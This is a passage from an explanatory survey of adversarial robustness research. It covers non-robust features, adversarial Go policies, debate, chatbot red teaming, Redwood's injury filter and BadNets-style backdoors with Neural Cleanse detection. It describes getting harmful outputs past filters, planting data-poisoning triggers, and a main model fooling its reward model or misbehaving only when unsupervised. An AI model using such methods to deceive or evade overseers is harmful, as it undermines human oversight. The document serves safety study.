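It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst change in a permitted set Δ:

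$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. Suppose one feature has a usefulness of 0.8 and an attacker can reduce it by 0.3, leaving 0.5. Another has a usefulness of 0.4 and the attacker can reduce it by 0.9. This second feature is non-robust, because the attack leaves it at −0.5, where it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both reduce the error on unaltered images.

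### Training on the wrong labels

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. They then took each training image, picked a target class, and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They relabeled the altered image as the target class, so a picture that people would call a cat might now be labeled "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

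If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. When the researchers picked the target classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a normally trained network.

In a harder version, they always used the next class on the list as the new label, so every altered cat was labeled "deer" and every altered dog "frog". A network that learned the visible shapes would then call real cats deer and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine groups of animals, networks scored 87.9% with the first version and 64.4% with the harder one, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The invisible changes must have contained information about what real deer and frogs look like to a classifier.

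### Training on "robustified" images

The other experiment removed the fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded the activity in its last hidden layer for each training image. For each one, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activity, then gave it the original image's label. The resulting "robustified" pictures should contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set, with no attacks during training.

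| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered test images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training on robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on the control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on robustified data gained much of the resistance that normally requires adversarial training, at least against the weaker attack. Ilyas and colleagues inferred that vulnerability depends on the dataset as well as on the training method.

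### What they meant by "misalignment"

Ilyas and colleagues used "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. They proved their result for a simple problem in which a classifier separates points drawn from two Gaussian distributions.

Suppose that every object has two measurements, which average 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second only 0.05. The second distinguishes the classes better because it varies so little within each class, so the most accurate classifier gives it 40 times the weight of the first. A typical member of the first class then scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and the classifier changes its answer if the score falls below zero. An attacker can cause this by lowering the second measurement by slightly more than 0.125, while changing only the first would require lowering it by more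 than 5.

A step of 0.125 is large relative to the data's variation, at two and a half standard deviations, but tiny by the measure people chose when they set the rules for attacks. In this model, the classifier's vulnerability comes entirely from the difference between these two measures. For a given total amount of variation, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. Adversarial training blends the two measures, which makes the classifier less sensitive to small steps but may reduce its accuracy.

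Ilyas and colleagues therefore called adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People wanted a classifier that used the same patterns they do, but trained it only for accuracy. This resembles reward hacking, except that the unintended patterns still give the right answer on ordinary photographs. The word "misalignment" here does not refer to a system with its own goals.

### Replies and corrections

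NeurIPS reviewers (2019) agreed early that the paper had merit and was original. The online journal *Distill* invited researchers to test and criticise it, and Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, edited the exchange. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two initially sceptical respondents, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, rebuilt the relabelling experiment and found that it worked.

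Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer thought the account was correct but too limited. Researchers on distribution shift already knew that models rely on superficial correlations, which stop holding when conditions change. Hendrycks and Gilmer saw adversarial examples as the worst case of such a change. They also warned that adversarial training can replace one superficial pattern with another. In one test, it cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the MIT team agreed that small pixel changes are only a fraction of what models should withstand, but said that most researchers had treated brittleness as a flaw that would disappear as models improved. They added that "the focus of our work is human-alignment", by which they meant whether models use patterns that people can perceive.

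Goh looked for a less interesting explanation of the 63.3%. When the target class is random, robust features start out unrelated to the new labels, but the attack may push them slightly towards the target, so that they weakly predict the new label. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), he trained a simple linear model using only features that he could prove were robust. It scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so at least that much of the accuracy could have come from leaked robust features. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet figure. The leak would be a larger share of the 63.3% for CIFAR-10, although guessing alone would score 10%. In the version with fixed target classes, the same method scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, and Goh found no leak. The MIT team said they had designed that version to rule out leaks.

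Goh also found a flaw in the definition. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), he mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part predicts nothing. The MIT team accepted this but pointed out that a network trained on such mixtures would have failed their fixed-target test.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran designed an attack to fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still gave the right answer. It fooled the target at least 98.6% of the time. The altered images fooled a fresh network only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how he measured the size of a change, compared with 52.1% and 82.5% for standard attacks. He then repeated the relabelling experiment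 with fixed target classes. A network trained on standard adversarial examples scored 23.7% or 33.2% on clean images, but one trained on his examples scored under 3%, because it had learned the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features, in which a classifier had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones after training on data with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A large network that trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if he stopped the training early.

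The MIT team replied that they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. Their claim was that fixing the bugs would not make adversarial examples disappear. This is weaker than their title, and it is consistent with Nakkiran's evidence. It is also the part that matters for safety, because it implies that more accurate models will keep using patterns people can't check unless designers act to prevent it.

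### Later tests of the features account

Researchers have since questioned how "useful" non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these features also help networks that learn from images without labels. They used three such methods, which learn by matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They divided each method's result by what the same method achieved on the original images, and took the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design.

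Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. Ilyas and colleagues had tested only that way of training, so the accuracies they reported still hold. But Li and colleagues' conclusion makes it harder to describe these features as real properties of deer and frogs that people miss.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reran the original experiments on CIFAR-10 and confirmed the relabelling result, with scores of 62.0% for random target classes and 33.4% for fixed ones. They then tested whether each altered image also affected four other networks trained on the same data from different starting points. If it hardly affected them, the attack had probably exploited a bug in one network. Under the smallest attack, which changed each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 64%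 of the successful examples looked like bugs by their loosest criterion. At a limit of 8, only 0.2% did. So Nakkiran and the MIT team were describing different attacks on the same networks. Bugs were also easy to disrupt, since about 86% of the images that fooled only one network were classified correctly again after being flipped, cropped or slightly rotated.

The robustified images have done less well. A network trained on them kept 42.2% accuracy against attacks with a limit of 3, but 2.0% at a limit of 8, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. A limit of 8 lets an attack change an image more than three times as much as the strongest attack in the 2019 table. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using fragile features, which it had somehow extracted from the "robust" images. Li and colleagues had also found that such networks were not very robust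 under AutoAttack. Designers therefore can't rely on cleaning the data to control which patterns a network learns.

### The general reading

Writers on AI risk were more interested in what happens when a system optimizes for a learned judgement than in photographs. Suppose a reward model, a network trained to score another system's answers, mistakenly rates one answer in 10,000 above every good answer. Anyone who checks a few hundred random answers will probably see nothing wrong. But a system that generates 30,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will choose a bad one about 95% of the time. Generating more answers makes a bad choice more likely, even though the reward model has not changed.

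Yudkowsky had made a similar prediction in 2018, in a comment on Christiano's research plans. He expected gradient descent, the standard training method, to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned, meaning inputs that look typical but break the intended labelling. He doubted that Goodfellow or anyone else would have a competitive method without such squiggles by the time people tried to build artificial general intelligence, though he would have given Goodfellow a billion dollars to try if Goodfellow thought he could use it. Christiano replied that classifying every altered image correctly probably takes more capacity and data than classifying most images correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that how dangerous advanced AI will be may depend on which of them is right.

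### Opponents that win by playing badly

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested whether the weakness was limited to vision by looking for it in simulated robots that had learned to compete in games by playing against old versions of their opponents. The attacker could control only the opponent's body and could not directly alter the victim's inputs. This addresses Gilmer's complaint that attackers in research papers had powers nobody has in practice.

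In one game a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial blocker for less than 3% of the time steps used to train its victims, and it won 86% of the time. It never stood up; it lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same adversary but did worse against normal opponents. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the adversary's success. Retraining the runner protected it from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced another that won by physically getting in the way.

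These victims were not especially good at their games, so a more capable system might be safer. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured it. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can easily beat this adversary, and human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

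KataGo's developer responded by training it on examples of the ring attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found that a new adversary still won 56% of games against a version from May 2024, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. They also ran nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. The final program beat nearly every adversary it had trained against, but a new one, trained with under 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games at a lower search setting. A program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of network, also lost to ring attacks. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same trick, and a person can easily learn to defend against all of them.

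Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because the program trains against an opponent from the start and has only a limited set of legal moves. The results are strong evidence that excellent average performance does not by itself produce good worst-case performance. They also show that a search process can find a weakness without a person designing the attack. But the researchers attacked frozen programs that could not learn from their losses, and they could query those programs as often as they liked. Extra search also helped the defended programs, although it did not stop the attacks from succeeding.

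### Helper models

FAR AI, a safety nonprofit where several of the Go researchers worked, applied these findings to alignment in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* in March 2023. It considered plans in which a helper model trains or checks the main model, and rated their risk by how able the main model is to fool the helper and whether it gains by doing so. It judged the risk high when the helper supplies the reward, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the main model's answers. The risk was low to medium, in its view, when the main model only imitates human examples, because the model has little to gain from fooling anyone, but this approach limits it to about human ability.

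A tool that inspects the finished model also carries a low to medium risk, since the model isn't rewarded for deceiving it. But developers reintroduce some pressure toward deception if they keep changing the training until the tool detects no problem. FAR AI was less worried about a main model with good aims that outsiders could trick, because such a model might be able to repair itself.

FAR AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solved" it meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These are personal estimates, as FAR AI said, and so are the risk ratings, but the argument about incentives does not depend on them. FAR AI preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helper has weaknesses, since progress in removing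 those weaknesses had been modest. People can also correct a helper while training continues, but the main model may find new errors faster than people can fix them.

### The narrow reading

A sceptic can accept all of these experiments and still deny that they show misalignment in the sense that worries people. KataGo's objective was to win, as its designers intended, and it lost because it misjudged a position. FAR AI itself noted that KataGo struggles with positions that require careful counting, and said such failures may reflect incompetence that disappears in truly intelligent systems. An image classifier has no aims. Its errors can show that it has learned the wrong patterns, but they are not evidence that a more general system would learn the wrong goals.

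The 2019 explanations also make altered photographs less alarming. If Ford and colleagues are right, the network's mistakes on these photographs follow from ordinary errors and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network is using real clues that its designers forgot to exclude but can penalise, as adversarial training does.

Direct evidence shows that adversarial training can bring machine and human vision closer together. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who attacked adversarially trained classifiers with changes of up to 30 units, where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The changes also affected what people saw, at least when they looked for less than a second, while random changes of the same size had no effect. To fool these classifiers, the attack had to make a picture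 look like something else. The essay takes this as a sign that Christiano may have been right and that better methods, perhaps with more computation, can remove the squiggles.

It also reports an argument by Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, about learned concepts in general. Grace notes that people once feared a programmer describing human values would leave out something essential, but image generators do not leave nostrils out of faces. The essay answers that a model can be right about nearly all natural inputs and still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

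The narrow reading is convincing for photographs, where researchers know which changes should not matter and can assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. A commenter on the essay pointed out that adversarial training depends on both that knowledge and that assumption. A powerful system that searches for ways to change the world has no fixed limit on the changes it may propose, and people would have to judge each unfamiliar outcome, which would be slow and expensive. The commenter added that human judgement may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

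## Adversaries used for training: GANs, debate and red teams

Machine learning researchers who doubted that anyone would attack their systems were happy to build attackers of their own. The best-known is half of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. A generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into a picture, and a discriminator *D* estimates the probability that a picture *x* came from the real data and not from the generator. They train on a single objective, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

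$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) is a zero-sum game between a generator and a discriminator. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation, the form Mądry and colleagues later used for attacks on images. In practice the two networks take turns to learn. If a picture is three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.75, the probability that the picture is real. Once the generator reproduces the data perfectly, the best possible output is 0.5 for every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, who improve by competing. Self-play is similar, in that a program learning Go by playing copies of itself faces an opponent that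 gets stronger as it does.

Researchers write these opponents' objectives and can change them when that helps, whereas a bank has no such control over burglars. Early in training, for example, the discriminator rejects crude pictures so confidently that the generator has almost no gradient to learn from, so Goodfellow and colleagues gave the generator a different objective with the same end point. The opponent is also present during development, while designers can still change the system. Each of its successes supplies a training example, whereas a successful theft costs the bank money and may teach it nothing. A training adversary also has a loss function and a score, which probably made it easier to accept than the hypothetical opponents in Yudkowsky's writing.

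### Searching for rare failures

In a 2016 essay, "Red teams", Christiano proposed using an adversary in training to make AI systems safer. A red team would search for inputs on which a system would behave catastrophically, and the developers would train the system on those inputs. Ordinary training may never correct a failure that occurs on one input in a billion, because that input may never appear in training.

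In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed how much testing it takes to find rare failures at random. They imagined a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. To show that crashes are rarer than that, the company would need at least 100 million test miles, and about 300 million without a crash for 95% confidence. Their own example was a simulated humanoid that learned to stand in fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000. A tester using random starting poses would need more than 300,000 further episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall.

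When failures are this rare, a search has almost no information about where to look. Uesato and his colleagues at DeepMind therefore trained a network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, using records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell often. They then drew many conditions at random and ran the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. For the median humanoid agent, this found a fall in 33 episodes instead of 110,000. For a simulated racing car, it found a crash in 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The median reductions across five agents were 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for the car. Including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor, the humanoid search was still 61 times faster than random testing.

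They also used the search to estimate an ordinary average. Suppose the tester draws starting conditions from a distribution *q* that favours dangerous ones, while *p* is the distribution the agent normally meets. Let *c* be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Over *n* trials, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t$$

If the tester tries a risky pose 50 times as often as it would normally occur, each fall from that pose counts as a fiftieth of a fall. With this correction, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000. This gave researchers who cared only about average performance a good reason to use an adversary.

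The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, and Uesato and colleagues say that it is insufficient when this assumption does not hold. This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about misaligned models, since if a model misbehaves only once it is capable enough, the records from its early training would contain no such failures.

### Two models arguing before a judge

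A search for failures also needs someone who can recognise them, and people may miss failures in answers they don't understand. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. If asked where to go on holiday, one might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the final point in the argument. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

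Irving and colleagues explained the appeal with an analogy from complexity theory. Let the judge be a program *H* that can make only quick checks. If one model offers an answer *x* to a question *q* and *H* checks it, the two can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* that passes?", which make up the class NP. An opponent who may reply with any *y* changes the question to

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \ H(q,x,y)$$

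and more turns add more alternations. If the number of turns can grow in step with some fixed power of the question's length, perfect players can settle anything in PSPACE, the much larger class (as most researchers believe) of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose a model states how many primes there are below 2^20, which is about a million. A judge who can only add and test whether a single number is prime couldn't recount them all. But the model must also state the count for each half of the range, and its opponent says which count is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after 20 halvings they disagree about one number, which the judge tests.

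The experiment in the paper was much simpler. A judge network learned to recognise MNIST digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two players who could see the whole digit then each named a label, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the researchers counted an image as lost if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to commit to one label, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

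So honesty had an advantage in this game. But the experiment did not test whether models would learn to be honest, because the players could not lie about a pixel and chose their moves by a search with full access to the judge. Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to a dark patch where an 8 would have a stroke.

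In the full proposal neither model has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues wrote that it contains "no adversary rewarded for fooling the human". That is true only if their central claim holds, because each model is rewarded for winning, by whatever means work on the judge. If the claim fails, debate could reward the better liar, which could do far more harm than the bad pictures that result from a weak discriminator in a GAN. Irving and colleagues also described other ways debate might fail. Judges may believe what they already wanted to believe. Both models might become honest and forget how to expose lies, so that the first to lie again would win. A strong enough model might manipulate the judge, though its opponent could win by pointing this out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the central claim holds for statements that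 are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters more persuasive than they are.

### Benchmarks that people try to break

Language researchers took up adversaries because their benchmarks were becoming too easy, a reason that had little to do with safety. Models outgrew GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, in about a year, and evidence was growing that they did well on such tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write questions that a current model would get wrong. They likened each writer to a "white hat" hacker, who breaks into systems to help their owners.

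The model read a passage and classified a further statement as true, false or neither. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The model failed to determine whether the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. Writers had up to five attempts per passage to fool the model in the first round and ten in later rounds, and other people checked every statement that succeeded. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the results and had people try to fool that one.

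| Round | Confirmed model errors, as a share of statements written | RoBERTa's accuracy without the new data | RoBERTa's accuracy after training on all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.33% | 54.0% | 73.8% |
| 2 | 8.07% | 24.2% | 48.9% |
| 3 | 8.60% | 22.4% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa, a leading language model of the time, scored so low without the new data partly because the tests contain only statements that had fooled a model, often one like it. Guessing would score 33%. Training on people's attacks clearly helped, and accuracy on SNLI, an ordinary benchmark for the same task, barely changed (92.7% before and 92.6% after). Robust image classifiers had lost much more accuracy on ordinary images. Even so, the improved model got more than half of the later questions wrong.

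*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the procedure into a public platform with four tasks, including hate speech detection. Confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of the examples collected for each task. Kiela and colleagues, many of them at Facebook, wrote that the average case is "much less interesting" than the worst case for systems in critical use. That fits the view of Yudkowsky's Coral, but Dynabench had no threat model. Its adversaries were annotators and linguists helping to build better tests, and its main result was still an error rate.

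Kiela and colleagues answered several objections to testing models on adversarial examples written by annotators. An earlier study had found that models trained only on adversarial questions got worse at ordinary ones, though models trained on a mixture did well on both. Annotators might also concentrate on one model's weakness until later models lost abilities that earlier ones had, so Kiela and colleagues recommended keeping the old tests. Each example cost about a dollar, compared with 50 to 64 cents for older datasets. They conceded ("Obviously, we can't") that they had no way to allow for future models that nobody had yet attacked.

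### Red teams for chatbots

In 2022 two laboratories used adversaries to look for harmful behaviour in chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model acted as the attacker and wrote questions, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Some of the questions that drew these replies were innocent, and some of the failures pointed to a fix. For example, the chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people that the researchers found 546 times in its training data. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 did not appear in an earlier dataset of attacks written by people.

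Perez and colleagues then rewarded the attacking model for each offensive reply, and its success rate passed 40%. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. GAN researchers knew this kind of repetition from generators that produce the same picture again and again. Penalizing the attacker for straying too far from its original style kept its questions more varied but made them less effective. The researchers suggested training attacker and chatbot together, as in a GAN, but left this to future work.

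For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers compared four versions of the model at each of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The versions were a plain model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that picked the least harmful of 16 draft replies, and one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

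Only the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew. Picking from 16 drafts gave the best protection at every size, though often because the assistant was evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which overturned an earlier result from fixed tests suggesting that prompting made models safer, much as attacks by Carlini and others had overturned benchmark results for image defences. Ganguli and colleagues also took the choices workers made while attacking the largest prompted model and used them to train the preference model behind the two stronger defences, so the attacks improved the system as well as testing it.

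Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and "Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" (2022). The 2016 paper left human attackers to other researchers, but by 2022 their company, Anthropic, was paying people to act as attackers.

### What a training adversary misses

About 50 of Anthropic's workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. A human red team is limited to the attacks its members think of trying, and an automated one to the failures its classifier can recognise. Perez and colleagues noted that outside attackers need to succeed only once, may seek a kind of harm the red team never looked for, and can reuse attacks that worked on other models. But the red team can query the model without limit, see inside it and act before they do.

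Suppose a model fails on one ordinary input in 10,000, and a red team can find nine-tenths of those failures, weighted by how often they occur. If training removes every failure the team finds and introduces no new ones, accidents become ten times rarer. The worst-case error is still 1 because some inputs still make the model fail, and an attacker who uses one of the remaining failures succeeds as easily as before.

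Developers must also be able to produce the input that triggers misbehavior, and sometimes they can't, even if they know what to look for. A model that misbehaved only when shown the factors of some enormous number would pass every test, because nobody could compute the factors. Similarly, a misaligned model might misbehave only after seeing convincing evidence that it was no longer supervised, and a red team would have to fake that evidence well enough to fool it.

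The usual reply is that reducing failures is still worthwhile. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested this most directly, in a Redwood Research project that Christiano had suggested. The researchers built a filter for a program that continues short stories, and treated any continuation that injured a character as a catastrophe. Contractors wrote injuries that the filter missed, a language model paraphrased them, and the contractors then used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the filter after each kind of attack.

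Training doubled the average time a contractor needed to beat the filter, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The remaining failures were also milder. One of the worst that got past the original filter revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst in a sample from the final filter implied that somebody's father had died earlier. However, members of the research team could still get descriptions of direct injuries past the final filter by using different tricks from the contractors.

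An ordinary test could not detect the improvement. On 100,033 new passages, the original and final filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Both were strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless passages, which mattered little because the program could write another continuation. Ziegler and colleagues said that much of the reliability came from this strictness and might not carry over to other tasks.

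The value of the extra time depends on the attacker. If contractors using the tool find failures at a steady rate, one who works for an hour has a 99% chance of beating the original filter and a 90% chance of beating the final one. After two hours, the chance of beating the final filter also reaches 99%. The extra time only delays a determined attacker, but a casual one may give up before finding a failure, and a user who isn't attacking may never encounter one.

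More recent work supports the reply within similar limits. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* noted in 2026 that adversarial training still works, but only against the kind of change used in training. Schwinn and colleagues found in 2025 that human jailbreakers did better than automated attacks. This implies a similar limit for language models, since a developer who trained only against automated attacks would leave unfixed many of the failures that people could find.

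## Backdoored networks, 2017 to 2022: from planted triggers to hidden goals

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone who helps train a model deliberately plants in it, and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Red teams look for failures that training left by accident, and whoever plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to try. Security researchers first studied backdoors as a reason to be careful about suppliers. By 2022, some people worried about misaligned AI were using backdoored models as stand-ins for models with hidden goals of their own.

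### A network that passes its test

Training a large network could take weeks, so many users paid somebody else to do it or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered the case where the trainer is an attacker. The user specifies the network's design and accepts the result only if it is accurate enough on images the trainer has never seen. The trainer wants to pass this test and still control what the network does when a chosen trigger appears in an image.

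Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data, adding examples that teach the wrong thing. They took MNIST digits, put a small bright mark in the bottom right corner, and labelled each marked digit as the next one up. The backdoored network got 0.48% of ordinary test images wrong, compared with 0.50% for a network trained on clean data, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked images.

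They then used American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. A network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of ordinary signs correctly. Three backdoored networks, each with a different sticker, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than one without a backdoor. On signs with the sticker it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without a backdoor.

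An ordinary test misses the backdoor because it samples ordinary inputs. Let τ be the share of those inputs that happen to contain the trigger, and let *e*₀ and *e*₁ be the error rates without it and with it. Then

$$E_{\text{avg}} = (1-\tau)\,e_0 + \tau\,e_1$$

The bottom right corner is dark in every MNIST image, so a backdoor triggered by bright pixels there has no effect on the test score. If one traffic sign in 100,000 carried a sticker that triggered a backdoor, and the network misread every such sign, its average error would rise by at most 0.001 of a percentage point. A bigger test set drawn from the same source would do little to help detect the backdoor, because the trigger would be just as rare in it.

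Gu and colleagues described adversarial examples as bugs in networks that nobody has tampered with. An attacker using adversarial examples usually has to calculate a separate change for each image, while a backdoor attacker knows the trigger in advance and can use it on almost any image. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if the problem of adversarial examples were solved, because neural networks are meant to recognise features and treat images differently based on them. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, extended the attack to agents that learn from reward. They found that poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data was enough, and that defences built for classifiers did not protect the agents.

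### Looking for the shortcut

A backdoor that works on every image is also a clue. It gives the network a shortcut to one label, so a small patch is enough to turn any picture into that label, while the other labels should need much larger changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), built a detector on this idea. For each label *t*, they searched for the smallest patch that would make the network *f* assign clean images *x* to it:

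$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(t,\ f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here *m* marks which pixels the patch covers, Δ gives their colours, and *A* pastes the patch onto the image. The loss ℓ falls as the network's output moves towards label *t*, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large patch. The detector then looks for a label whose patch is unusually small. Suppose the median patch covers 59 pixels and half the patches are within 7 pixels of this. A label that needs only 12 pixels is 47 below the median. Dividing 47 by 7 × 1.48, where 1.48 is a standard correction factor, gives an anomaly score of 4.5. Wang and colleagues treated any score above 2 as a sign of infection.

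All six backdoored networks scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The search did not always recover the attacker's trigger. For digits, it found a patch of about 12 pixels in the same corner as the original, which had 16. For one face recogniser, it found a patch in a different part of the picture, less than a tenth the size of the original, that set off the same behaviour. In another face recogniser, with 1,283 names, it flagged the infected name but also 23 uninfected ones.

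The method assumes that most labels are clean and that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows this can use a different kind of trigger. Researchers soon used triggers such as a faint change spread over the whole image or an everyday object like a red car.

### Contests between planters and detectors

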